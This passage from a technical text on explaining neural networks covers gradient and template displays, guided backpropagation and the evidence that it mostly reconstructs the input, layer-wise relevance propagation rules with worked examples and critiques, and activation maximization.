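At the point (2, 1.5) both ReLUs are active, so $f = x_1 - 1$. The template is (1, 0), the constant is −1 and the output is 1. At (2, 0.5) only the left-hand ReLU is active, so $f = x_1 - x_2$. The template is now (1, −1), the constant is 0 and the output is 1.5.

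At (2, 1.5) the template gives $x_2$ no weight because raising $x_2$ lowers one ReLU's output and raises the other's by the same amount. Yet setting $x_2$ to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 2. A dark pixel in a gradient display therefore means only that small changes to it don't affect the output. The deconvnet gives (1, 0) at both points because, without pooling, its backward rule doesn't use the input.

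Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning*, put this in a general form. A max-affine spline is the largest of several affine functions:

$$z(x) = \max_r\,(\alpha_r \cdot x + \beta_r)$$

ReLU is the larger of 0 and $x$, the absolute value is the larger of $x$ and $-x$, and max pooling takes the largest of its inputs, so each is a max-affine spline, meaning a maximum of affine functions. A layer with many outputs is a stack of these splines, and a convolutional network is a chain of such layers. The whole network is still piecewise affine, though it need not be a maximum of affine functions. *Max-Affine Spline Insights into Deep Generative Networks* (2020) describes the network as dividing its input space into regions with flat sides and applying one fixed affine map in each.

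On this account, a classifier has a template for every class. It takes the inner product of each template with the image, adds the constant $b(x)$ and picks the class with the highest total. Each template is a matched filter, like a first-layer filter, but it is valid only in the region where the input lies, and the template itself may lie outside that region. In the small network, the template at (2, 1.5) is (1, 0), but at the point (1, 0) the right-hand ReLU is inactive and the template is (1, −1). So a gradient display, unlike a picture of a first-layer filter, does not show what the unit responds to most. It also leaves out $b(x)$, which changes from region to region too. At (2, 1.5), the template contributes 2 to the output and the constant subtracts 1.

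This holds exactly only if the nonlinearities are piecewise affine. To fit the max-affine form, they must also be convex, because a maximum of affine functions is always convex. In a longer version of the theory, Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that a large class of networks, including residual and recurrent ones, can be written as spline operators, and as chains of max-affine spline operators when the nonlinearities are both piecewise affine and convex. With a smooth nonlinearity such as the sigmoid, the gradient gives only the first-order approximation that Simonyan and colleagues started from. *A max-affine spline approximation of neural networks using the Legendre transform* (Perrett, Wood and Brown, 2023) drops both requirements. Its algorithm approximates a whole network at once and requires the network's function to be bounded and have a well-defined second derivative, though in their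 experiments the second-derivative condition was not strictly necessary.

### Templates for sequences

A recurrent network applies the same layer at every step, so over a whole sequence it amounts to a deep network with shared weights. Baraniuk, Wang and Balestriero (2019), in *A Max-Affine Spline Perspective of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that it is a piecewise-affine spline whenever its nonlinearities are piecewise affine and convex. Take a simple network with ReLU in place of tanh:

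$$h(t+1) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W h(t) + U x(t) + b\big)$$

Let $D(t)$ be the diagonal matrix of 1s and 0s for step $t$. Replacing each ReLU by its matrix and substituting each state into the next gives the weight of the input $x(t)$ in the final state $h(T)$:

$$A_t = D(T-1)\,W\,D(T-2)\,W \cdots D(t+1)\,W\,D(t)\,U$$

The final state is the sum of all the $A_t\, x(t)$, plus a term for the initial state and a constant. One unit's rows from each $A_t$, set side by side, form a template that is as long as the sequence and specific to that input.

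Suppose a single unit with $h(t+1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(h(t) + x(t) - 1)$ starts at 0. The inputs 3, 1, 2 produce the states 2, 2, 3. The ReLU is active at every step, so the template is (1, 1, 1). The inputs 3, −4, 2 produce the states 2, 0, 1. The ReLU is inactive at the second step, which blocks the gradient to the first two inputs, so the template is (0, 0, 1). The −4 gets no weight even though it erased the 3. If it were 0, the final state would be 2 rather than 1. A template can therefore miss an input that resets a unit, such as a closing quotation mark.

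The example also shows how the network builds its partition over time. After one step, sequences fall into two groups, depending on whether the ReLU was active, and each later step can split every group again. A network with $n$ units has at most $2^n$ patterns per step and $2^{nT}$ after $T$ steps, though many of these may be impossible.

Baraniuk and colleagues used the formula to improve training. The initial state $h(0)$ enters the final state through the product $D(T-1)W \cdots D(0)W$. If the noise doesn't switch any ReLU, setting $h(0)$ to small random values with variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2$ times the squared size of that product to the expected squared error. Random initial states therefore penalize large products, which also make gradients explode over long sequences. Baraniuk and colleagues report that random initial states brought simple recurrent networks close to the best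 results of the time on several datasets. This supports the algebra but doesn't show that people can read the templates.

Most well-known recurrent networks don't meet the theory's conditions. The tanh and sigmoid in an LSTM are smooth, not piecewise linear. Replacing them with piecewise-linear versions would not be enough, because the gates multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, and the product of two affine functions is generally not affine. Balestriero and Baraniuk cover LSTMs and gated recurrent units only by approximation. An LSTM cell still has a gradient, but it describes only the cell's response to very small changes.

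Some researchers have instead designed networks that are easier to analyse. Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, removed the nonlinearity altogether and made the recurrent weights depend on the input, so that each symbol $x$ has its own matrix $W_x$ and constant $b_x$:

$$h(t+1) = W_{x(t)}\, h(t) + b_{x(t)}$$

The final state is then exactly a sum of one contribution from each symbol and one from the initial state. But a symbol also selects the matrix that multiplies everything before it, and its contribution doesn't include that effect. A symbol that wipes the memory could have a contribution of zero, like the −4 in the example above.

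Researchers still use piecewise-linear recurrent networks when they need a model they can analyse mathematically. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the state of the art for learning a mathematically tractable model of the system behind a measured time series. *Uncovering the Functional Roles of Nonlinearity in Memory* (2025) applies mostly linear networks of this kind to memory tasks, where a researcher can track which linear region the hidden state occupies at each step.

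### Sharper pictures

Gradient displays of image classifiers are usually noisy, with scattered bright dots that are densest around the object. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation produce clean outlines, which for several years seemed to be a clear improvement.

Zeiler and Fergus took the nine strongest activations of each channel they displayed, projected each one separately to pixels, and set the results beside the original patches. For one channel in the fifth layer, the patches had little in common, but the projections all showed grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and combinations of edges and colours in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in varied poses in the fifth.

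Zeiler and Fergus also used their displays to improve AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very high and very low frequencies but little in between, and projections from its second layer contained artefacts that they attributed to the large stride. They reduced the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. The artefacts disappeared and classification improved. This was a success for visualizing features, although a plot of the weights was enough to diagnose the first-layer problem.

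To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over three images and recorded how the strongest channel in the fifth layer responded. The channel's activity fell sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection. In one image, the strongest channel responded to text on a car, while the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. An accurate display of a strongly active channel therefore does not necessarily explain the network's decision.

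When Springenberg and colleagues applied the deconvnet to a network with no pooling layers, it produced no recognizable structure for higher layers. They suggested that units in these layers respond to so many different patterns that no single picture can represent them, and that the display therefore has to use information from a particular input image. Guided backpropagation gets this information from the pattern of active ReLUs, and its pictures were sharp with or without pooling.

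In 2016 Grün and colleagues presented guided backpropagation as the sharpest of these methods and used it to compare four architectures on two photographs. The pictures became more sharply focused as the networks' error rates fell, from 41.8% for AlexNet to 23.4% for ResNet-101. The researchers took this as a sign that visualization can help explain performance, which assumes that a sharper picture shows more about what the network has learned.

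### How the image comes back

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed that this assumption is wrong. The template can't explain the extra sharpness, because all three rules give the same result in a linear network. So they analysed a small convolutional network with ReLUs and random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a display of its features should look like noise.

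Their network has $N$ filters $w_i$, a ReLU after each, and an output layer with weights $V_{ij}$ from filter $i$ at patch $j$. All the weights come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $c$. If $y_j$ is the $j$-th patch of the image, guided backpropagation sends this signal back to it:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{ReLU}(V_{ij})\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[\,w_i \cdot y_j > 0\,]$$

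With many filters, the sum is close to $N$ times the average of one term. Because $V$ and $w$ are independent, that average is the product of two averages. The average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(V)$ is $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is positive because ReLU removes the negative weights.

For the filters, split each $w$ into a part along the patch and a part at right angles to it. The condition $w \cdot y_j > 0$ keeps only the filters that point towards the patch rather than away from it. Their sideways parts are as likely to point one way as the other, so these cancel, and only the patch itself is left:

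| Display | Average signal from above | Average filter | Average term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $0$ | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}$ | $0$ |
| Deconvnet, no pooling | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Guided backpropagation | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$ | $\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}$ | $\frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j\rVert}$ |

Guided backpropagation returns a scaled copy of every patch, and the overlapping copies add up to something close to the original image. The match is closest when all patches have about the same length, since the method rescales each one. Starting the signal from a different output makes no difference. The gradient and the deconvnet average to zero, leaving only random fluctuations.

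The result depends on filters being small. Nie and colleagues estimate that the number of filters needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of weights in each filter. For filters of 3 × 3 × 3 weights, on the order of a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit has weights for the whole image, so the number needed is very large. In their experiments, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units reproduced a 64 × 64 image of a cat less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters reproduced the full-sized image.

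Max pooling explains why the deconvnet produces recognizable pictures in networks like AlexNet. The largest value in a pooling window is nearly always positive, so the switches send the signal mostly to ReLUs that were active in the forward pass. The deconvnet's own ReLU rule ignores forward values, so adding the switches makes it behave much like guided backpropagation. When Nie and colleagues added pooling to their random network, the deconvnet produced a picture of the cat instead of noise. Zeiler and Fergus had found early evidence of this in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), where deconvnet reconstructions contained many of the image's edges with max pooling but no discernible structure with average pooling.

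The argument extends easily to deep random networks, because the signal arriving at the first layer is still roughly normally distributed around zero. Extending it to trained networks is harder because their filters are no longer random. Patches without edges, for example, may activate none of the filters, in which case the displays omit them and recover only part of the image.

To explain why even this partial copy doesn't depend on the class, Nie and colleagues note that in VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the weights leading into two different units of the first fully connected layer have very similar histograms. They infer that all the units in that layer send back nearly the same picture. This inference is the weakest step in their argument, because two sets of weights can have identical histograms and still be arranged quite differently.

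The experiments on VGG-16 support the conclusion more directly. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nie and colleagues picked two classes at random, made a display for each class and measured the distance between the two displays. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda almost imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient display changed considerably, but the other two hardly changed. When they kept the trained convolutional layers and randomized the fully connected layers, which turn convolutional features into class scores, the guided backpropagation display stayed almost the same.

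This is strong evidence that the two sharper displays don't explain a class score, since a display that explains the score should change with the class. It is weaker evidence that the gradient does explain it. The gradient display also changed a lot between classes in the random network, where the classes meant nothing. Two patterns of noise are always far apart, so a display that changes with the class may still be uninformative.

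In Grün and colleagues' comparison of architectures, sharper guided pictures may reflect how well an architecture passes the image back rather than what it has learned. Nie and colleagues saw grid-like textures in guided pictures from ResNet-50, even when its weights were random. They suspect that the textures come from the network's skip connections, which carry activations past some of the layers.

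### Uses that remain

The gradient is still the right display for showing which small changes to an image would alter a unit's activation. It also carries some information about location. Simonyan and colleagues used it in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest with a network that had not been trained on object locations. They took the colours of the brightest 5% of pixels in each map as a sample of the object and those of the dimmest 30% as background, then used a colour-based segmentation program to separate the two. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner and 50.0% for their own entry the year before, both of which were trained on locations. The segmentation step contributed to this result, because the maps often highlighted only the most distinctive part of an object. Activation maximization also uses gradients.

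The deconvnet is mainly useful for comparing several strong activations of one channel, as in the grass example. Nie and colleagues' result for class scores is a good reason to check whether displays of convolutional channels are equally insensitive to the choice of channel, though it doesn't prove that they are. One check is to make the same display for another channel at the same position. If the two pictures look alike, they show the image rather than the feature. Covering the highlighted region and measuring the drop in activation is a better test because it doesn't depend on any backward rule.

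Guided backpropagation shows which structures in the image the convolutional layers let through. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses a variant to look for the cues a network uses to recognize that a photograph is upside down. It explains that a pixel stands out only if some path connects it to the output along which every ReLU is active and every partial derivative is positive. This rules out pixels whose only influence is to suppress the output. But the remaining pixels may matter just as much for other outputs, so the picture can only suggest which cues the network uses.

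Later researchers have mostly stopped trying to sharpen the gradient by adjusting the ReLU rule alone. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Grün and colleagues place in the same family, divides the activation among the pixels instead of measuring how sensitive it is to each one. Using random weights has become a general test for displays of every kind.

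## Dividing an activation among its inputs: layer-wise relevance propagation

A gradient display shows how an activation would respond to small changes in the pixels, but not how much each pixel contributed to the activation's current value. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, calculates these contributions. It passes the value of one unit back through the network, dividing it at each neuron among that neuron's inputs. The amounts that reach the pixels, or the words of a text, form a heatmap, and their sum roughly equals the unit's original value.

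### The rules

Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), describe the procedure for class scores. It works the same way for any other unit:

1. Run the input through the network and store every activation $a_j$.
2. Set the relevance of the chosen unit to its activation, and the relevance of all other units in its layer to zero.
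3. At each neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$, compute the contribution $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ of every input $j$, and send that input the fraction $z_{jk} / \sum_l z_{lk}$ of $R_k$.
4. Add up what each input receives from all the neurons above it. This sum is its own relevance $R_j$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 down to the pixels.

The fractions at each neuron add up to 1, so the total stays the same from layer to layer unless a neuron adds a constant to its sum. The constant then receives a share that isn't passed back to earlier layers, so the pixels' total can differ from the activation. At a max-pooling layer, the largest input receives the full amount.

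Step 3 is the basic rule. It becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, if a neuron's contributions are 100 and −99, its output is only 1, but its inputs still receive 100 and −99. The other rules reduce this effect. The epsilon rule adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator. The gamma rule increases every positive weight by $\gamma$ times its own value. The alpha-beta rule divides $\alpha R_k$ among the positive contributions and $-\beta R_k$ among the negative ones, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only positive contributions count.

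Take a neuron with inputs (1, 2), weights (3, −1) and no constant. Its contributions are 3 and −2, and its output is 1.

| Rule | Relevance of the two inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | (3, −2) | 1 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | (2.4, −1.6) | 0.8 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | (2, −1) | 1 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| Positive only | (1, 0) | 1 |

The basic, gamma and positive-only rules all keep the total at 1, but differ in whether the second input counts heavily against the activation, slightly against it or not at all. A single activation therefore has at least three heatmaps with the correct total.

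In a ReLU network the basic rule turns out to be the gradient in another form. Write each neuron's relevance as $R_k = a_k c_k$. For an active neuron, $a_k$ equals the denominator in step 3, so the two cancel:

$$R_j = a_j \sum_{k\ \text{active}} w_{jk}\, c_k$$

The factor $c_j$ is therefore the gradient, and a pixel's relevance is its value times its entry in the template. The earlier network $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$ has template (1, 0) and output 1 at the point (2, 1.5). The basic rule assigns relevances of (2, 0) to the inputs and −1 to the constant. The positive-only rule assigns (0.5, 0.5) to the inputs, because it counts the positive contribution of $x_2$ to the second ReLU and ignores its negative contribution to the first.

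The basic rule is also noisy because it follows the gradient. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input of VGG-16. The basic rule's heatmap changed by 1.5%, while the other rules' heatmaps changed by 0.06% to 0.11%.

Samek and colleagues recommend using the epsilon rule for the fully connected layers near the output, gamma or alpha-beta for the convolutional layers, and special rules for the pixels. They say that using the epsilon rule throughout an image classifier can give poor results. Researchers usually choose rules partly for readability. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, quote an overview of the method that advises asking the user which kind of explanation is easiest to understand. A rule chosen this way may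 make the picture clearer without making it more faithful. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) says researchers should report their rules and parameters and compare the maps with those of other methods, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) says they should justify the rule for each layer.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, tried to give the rules a firmer theoretical basis. A first-order Taylor expansion of a whole deep network is unreliable because the network's gradient changes from one small region to the next. A single neuron is much simpler, so they expanded each neuron separately and chained the results.

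Suppose that near the current input, a neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant $c_k$. Choose a reference input $\tilde a$ at which the neuron's weighted sum is just zero, called a root point. Since an active ReLU is linear, the expansion has no higher-order terms, and input $j$ receives

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = (a_j - \tilde a_j)\, w_{jk}\, c_k$$

An input's relevance is thus the effect of moving it from its reference value to its actual value. For the neuron with weights (3, −1), every point with $3\tilde a_1 = \tilde a_2$ is a root, and each rule corresponds to a different one:

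| Rule | Root point | Distance from (1, 2) | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 0) | 2.24 | (3, −2) |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.71 | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Positive only | (0.67, 2) | 0.33 | (1, 0) |
| Nearest root | (0.7, 2.1) | 0.32 | (0.9, 0.1) |

The last row is a rule that Samek and colleagues list for first layers. It gives the second input positive relevance despite its negative weight, because an input of 2 inhibits the neuron slightly less than an input of 2.1 would. The four answers differ because they compare the same input with different alternatives, so none of them is wrong. A heatmap normally doesn't show these alternatives.

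For one neuron, the theory explains what a rule means and gives a reason to prefer some rules over others. Samek and colleagues argue that a root near the actual input is a more relevant comparison than the distant origin. But the theory doesn't determine which root is right, and the argument for extending it from one neuron to a deep network is shaky.

One problem is that $c_k$, which is treated as a constant, depends on the activations. Samek and colleagues reply that nested sums dilute this dependence, which makes the approximation plausible but doesn't bound the error. Sixt and Landgraf make the more basic objection that the expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same linear region of the network as the input, which the rules don't ensure. They computed the roots for 1,000 inputs to a small, random three-layer network, and all four rules they tested placed some roots outside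 the region.

They also proved that the theory puts too few constraints on the heatmap. If the roots stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the whole chain reduces to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root. If the roots move with the input, their rate of movement enters the relevance of the layer below, and a suitable choice of roots can then produce any heatmap. A derivation by deep Taylor decomposition is therefore not evidence that a heatmap is faithful.

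Gibaru and Nyiri treat relevance as a flow through the network that must conserve its total, and choose the flow closest to a reference flow, as measured by relative entropy. The basic, alpha-beta and positive-only rules all solve this problem, with different references computed from the forward pass. This gives the rules a common foundation, but someone still has to choose the reference.

### Gates in recurrent networks

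An LSTM needs one more rule, because its gates multiply signals. If a signal of 0.5 passes through a gate at 0.8, the product is 0.4, and there's no obvious way to divide 0.4 between the two factors. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) give all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate.

Their first reason is that the signal is designed to carry the information, while the gate only controls how much of it gets through, like a weight. The gate still affects the result indirectly, since a nearly closed gate makes the product small, so it receives little relevance from above.

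The other reason comes from deep Taylor decomposition. If $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the weighted sums behind the gate and the signal, their product is $\sigma(z_g)\tanh(z_s)$. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the product is zero only when $z_s = 0$. The nearest root therefore has the same $z_g$ as the input, and a quantity that doesn't change between the root and the input gets no relevance. The division is approximate because tanh flattens out for large signals, but it would be exact if ReLU replaced tanh.

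The rule also determines how relevance fades with time. If the candidate content $g$ depends only on the current input, the content that a cell stored at step $s$ receives relevance in proportion to

$$i(s)\, g(s) \prod_{r > s} f(r)$$

where the product runs over all later values of the forget gate. An early word can matter as much as a late one if the forget gate stays at 1, but its share halves at every step if the gate is at 0.5.

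Arras and colleagues tested the rule on arithmetic, where the right answer is known. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, to add two marked numbers in a sequence. With signal-takes-all, the correlation between each number and its relevance was 0.99995, and the two numbers received 99.95% of all relevance. Rules that gave the gate half of the relevance, or a share based on the size of its input, reached correlations between 0.01 and 0.51. For subtraction, only signal-takes-all and gradient × input produced correlations near 1 for the first number and near −1 for the second.

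They also removed up to five words from each of 1,849 film-review sentences, in order of relevance, and recorded how a sentiment classifier's accuracy changed. For sentences that the network had classified correctly, signal-takes-all found the important words somewhat better than gradient × input and about as well as occlusion, which sets one word at a time to zero and measures the effect. The other gate rules did hardly better than choosing words at random.

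These results are good, but they come from networks whose gates had little information to store. The arithmetic scores got worse with more memory cells, possibly because the gates had begun to store the numbers. In another experiment, an LSTM predicted the score in a game where coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. The network used the moneybag to open an input gate, so signal-takes-all gave the moneybag no relevance. Rules that let relevance through the gate did detect it. *RUDDER* (2018) warns of the same problem. A signal-takes-all heatmap, like a template, can therefore miss an input that resets a cell through its forget gate.

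*Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) assigns relevance to whole paths through an LSTM cell, not just to the cell's inputs, which makes it possible to find the relevance of any set of neurons.

### Answering questions about pictures

Samek and colleagues applied relevance propagation to a network that combines convolutional and recurrent parts. An LSTM reads a question such as "what material is it?", a convolutional network processes a computer-generated picture of coloured blocks and balls, and further layers compare pairs of image locations given the question. The network answered 93.3% of the test questions correctly.

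For the words, they used the epsilon rule with signal-takes-all and counted how often each word was among the three most relevant in its question. In counting questions, the most frequent were "what" (9,363 times), "how" (7,975) and "many" (5,063). With gradient × input, they were "things", "objects" and "the". In questions about whether two objects had the same shape, "shape" was counted 5,534 times with relevance propagation but wasn't among the top three words with gradient × input.

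For the pictures, they used the positive-only rule and looked at six of the network's very confident answers, three right and three wrong. One of the wrong answers was to a question about the colour of a purple object almost hidden behind a grey cube. The network answered "gray", and the heatmap was brightest on the cube. In the other two errors, the object brightest in the heatmap also had the colour the network gave. The maps suggest that the network recognized colours well enough but picked the wrong object.

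That diagnosis is useful, but it's easy to read too much into it. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network, to 93.47% accuracy, and made 1,000 positive-only heatmaps. The maps changed when they changed the question, but looked the same when they kept the question and mapped the evidence for a wrong answer. A map can show which object the network singled out in response to the question, since that affects the activations in its middle layers, but it doesn't show why the last layers chose one answer over another.

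### When the starting point stops mattering

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) had already found the cause in *When Explanations Lie*. Under the positive-only rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. A long product of such matrices generally approaches rank 1, which means it turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same final vector.

Suppose every layer had two neurons and used the matrix

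$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose every layer redistributes relevance with the same matrix, whose columns are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). Each column adds up to 1, so the total relevance is conserved. Starting with all the relevance on the first neuron gives (0.6, 0.4) after one layer and (0.48, 0.52) after two. Starting on the second gives (0.3, 0.7) and then (0.39, 0.61). Each layer shrinks the difference between the two results to 30% of what it was, so after five layers they differ by only about 0.002. The total is still exact, but the heatmap barely depends on which neuron the relevance started from. Negative entries in the matrix can prevent this convergence, which is why the basic rule is not affected.

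Sixt and colleagues confirmed the effect on 200 photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Positive-only heatmaps for the correct class and for a random class had a structural similarity very close to 1, the value for identical pictures, while methods that don't converge scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The common setting of alpha = 2 and beta = 1 also converged, despite its negative entries.

One response from the method's defenders is to restrict the positive-only rule to the convolutional layers and use the basic or epsilon rule above them, as Samek and colleagues advise for image classifiers. The heatmaps then change with the class, but Sixt and colleagues found that in VGG-16 the upper layers could only brighten or darken coarse patches of a fixed picture. In ResNet-50, the mixture of rules didn't solve the problem. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*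 (2018) proposes subtracting a heatmap for all the other classes. This makes the differences visible, but Sixt and colleagues point out that the underlying convergence remains.

Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek replied in 2022 with a test on the pictures of blocks and balls, for which the correct regions are known. The positive-only maps marked the right objects particularly well, and the three researchers suggested that convergence might matter only in extremely deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf responded to this with their experiment on wrong answers, which showed fairly decisively that a map can mark the right object and still be independent of the answer.

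*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading such maps as pictures of the input information that the network uses, rather than as scores for the inputs. This reading fits the evidence better, but it drops the claim that a map divides a particular activation among the inputs.

The damage should be smaller for a unit in an early layer, because its relevance passes through fewer matrices. A positive-only map for a deep unit needs to be compared with the map for another channel, just as a deconvnet picture does.

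ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, has both positive and negative hidden values, and Gibaru and Nyiri found that the positive-only rule loses part of the network's output. Of the rules they tested, the one that let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary with each neuron's activity gave the most faithful maps.

### One channel at a time

A heatmap for a class mixes the contributions of many features. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, separate them with a small change. On the way back from the output, they stop at a chosen layer, set the relevance of every channel to zero except for a selected set $\theta$, and continue:

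$$R_{j \leftarrow k}(x \mid \theta) = \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_l z_{lk}}\; \mathbf{1}[k \in \theta]\; R_k(x)$$

The shares depend only on the forward pass, so the maps for all the channels in a layer add up to the ordinary heatmap. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap mainly marks the head. In the separate maps, one channel for red spots and one for black eyes mark the head, while two channels for dots mark the body and contribute the most.

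Achtibat and colleagues also choose dataset examples by a channel's relevance to a class instead of its activation. For one channel of VGG-16, the images with the highest activation suggested that it responds to white strokes. The images with the highest relevance showed that the network uses the channel mostly to detect writing, especially watermarks on photographs of safes, mops, whistles and can openers. The channel also helps the network recognize a puma's whiskers and a spider's web.

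Relevance shows what a channel is used for, which its activations alone may not reveal. Four channels in a later layer of VGG-16 all respond to buttons and have partly similar activation maps. For the class "remote control", the two that respond most strongly to round buttons have positive relevance, and one that responds most strongly to keyboard keys has negative relevance. For "laptop computer", the signs are reversed. Someone who wants to predict when a channel will activate still needs ordinary dataset examples, because images chosen by relevance leave out everything that activates the channel without affecting the class.

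Researchers now also apply relevance propagation to single neurons in language models. *CRANE* (2026) looks for neurons that matter for a particular language, using rules adapted to transformers, the architecture behind these models.

Achtibat and colleagues tested their displays on people without expert knowledge. They trained one classifier to rely on a black border around the image and another to ignore it, then asked participants to tell from the explanations whether the border had influenced a prediction. With the channel maps and examples, participants answered correctly in 89.1% of the cases where the border had influenced the prediction and 72.6% of the cases where it hadn't. With Grad-CAM, a coarser heatmap method, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. With integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path to the image, they were 53.7% and 49.7%, close to chance. Participants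 knew in advance which cue to look for, so the study doesn't show that they could have discovered it themselves. Their impressions also didn't match their accuracy, since they were most confident with integrated gradients and rated the channel maps as the least clear.

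## Generating an image that excites a unit or reproduces its activations

Activation maximization makes a new image by gradient ascent on a unit's activation. It doesn't need an existing image, as a heatmap does, or a collection of images, as dataset examples do. A closely related method, inversion, changes the pixels until the activations of a whole layer match those of a given photograph. Both methods adjust the image and leave the network's weights unchanged.

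### The algorithm

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method. They looked for the input of a fixed length $\rho$ that most excites a unit:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} a(x)$$

To search for it, they did the following:

1. Give every pixel a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient $\nabla a(x)$.
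3. Take a step in that direction, $x \leftarrow x + \eta \nabla a(x)$.
4. Rescale the image to the average length of images in the dataset.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the activation hardly rises any more.

For $a(x)$ they used the unit's weighted sum before the nonlinearity. This matters with ReLU, because the output of a unit that is inactive on the starting image has zero gradient, so the image would never change.

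Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image (all zeros, to which they added the average training image at the end) and replaced the fixed length with a penalty on large pixel values, $\lambda\|x\|^2$. Some such limit is necessary, as it is for a first-layer filter. Take a unit with two pixels and weights $w = (3, 4)$, whose gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Subtracting $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$ from the activation changes the gradient to $w - x$, and with a step size of 0.5 the ascent goes like this:

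| Step | Image | Activation | Activation minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1.5, 2) | 12.5 | 9.38 |
| 2 | (2.25, 3) | 18.75 | 11.72 |
| 3 | (2.625, 3.5) | 21.88 | 12.30 |
| Limit | (3, 4) | 25 | 12.5 |

Each step halves the remaining distance to (3, 4), which is the filter itself. Doubling the penalty would give (1.5, 2), the same pattern at half the contrast. A deep unit's gradient changes with the image, so the ascent may stop at a local optimum, and a different penalty may lead to a different pattern. In practice people often stop after a fixed number of steps or at a chosen activation, as Nguyen and colleagues describe. The method needs an input that can change by small amounts, so recurrent units that take text as input require a variant.

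### What to maximize

*Feature Visualization* lists five targets, which produce different pictures:

| Target | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| Neuron | $a_c(p)$ at one position $p$ |
| Channel | $\sum_p a_c(p)$ |
| Layer | $\sum_c \sum_p a_c(p)^2$ |
| Class score | $S_k$ |
| Class probability | $e^{S_k} / \sum_j e^{S_j}$ |

A neuron's picture can contain structure only within its receptive field, while a channel's picture tends to repeat the pattern across the image because every copy adds to the sum. DeepDream, Google's 2015 program for making dreamlike pictures, uses the layer target. The gradient of $a^2$ is $2a\nabla a$, so the ascent gives the most weight to the activations that are already largest.

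A class's probability, unlike its score, can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. If there are two classes with scores of 5 and 4, the first has a probability of 0.73. Lowering the second score to 0 raises this to 0.99 without adding anything to the image that belongs to the first class. Simonyan and colleagues therefore maximized the score, and they found that maximizing the probability gave less striking pictures. *Feature Visualization* also reports better pictures from scores, but offers another possible reason, that the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, is harder to optimize through.

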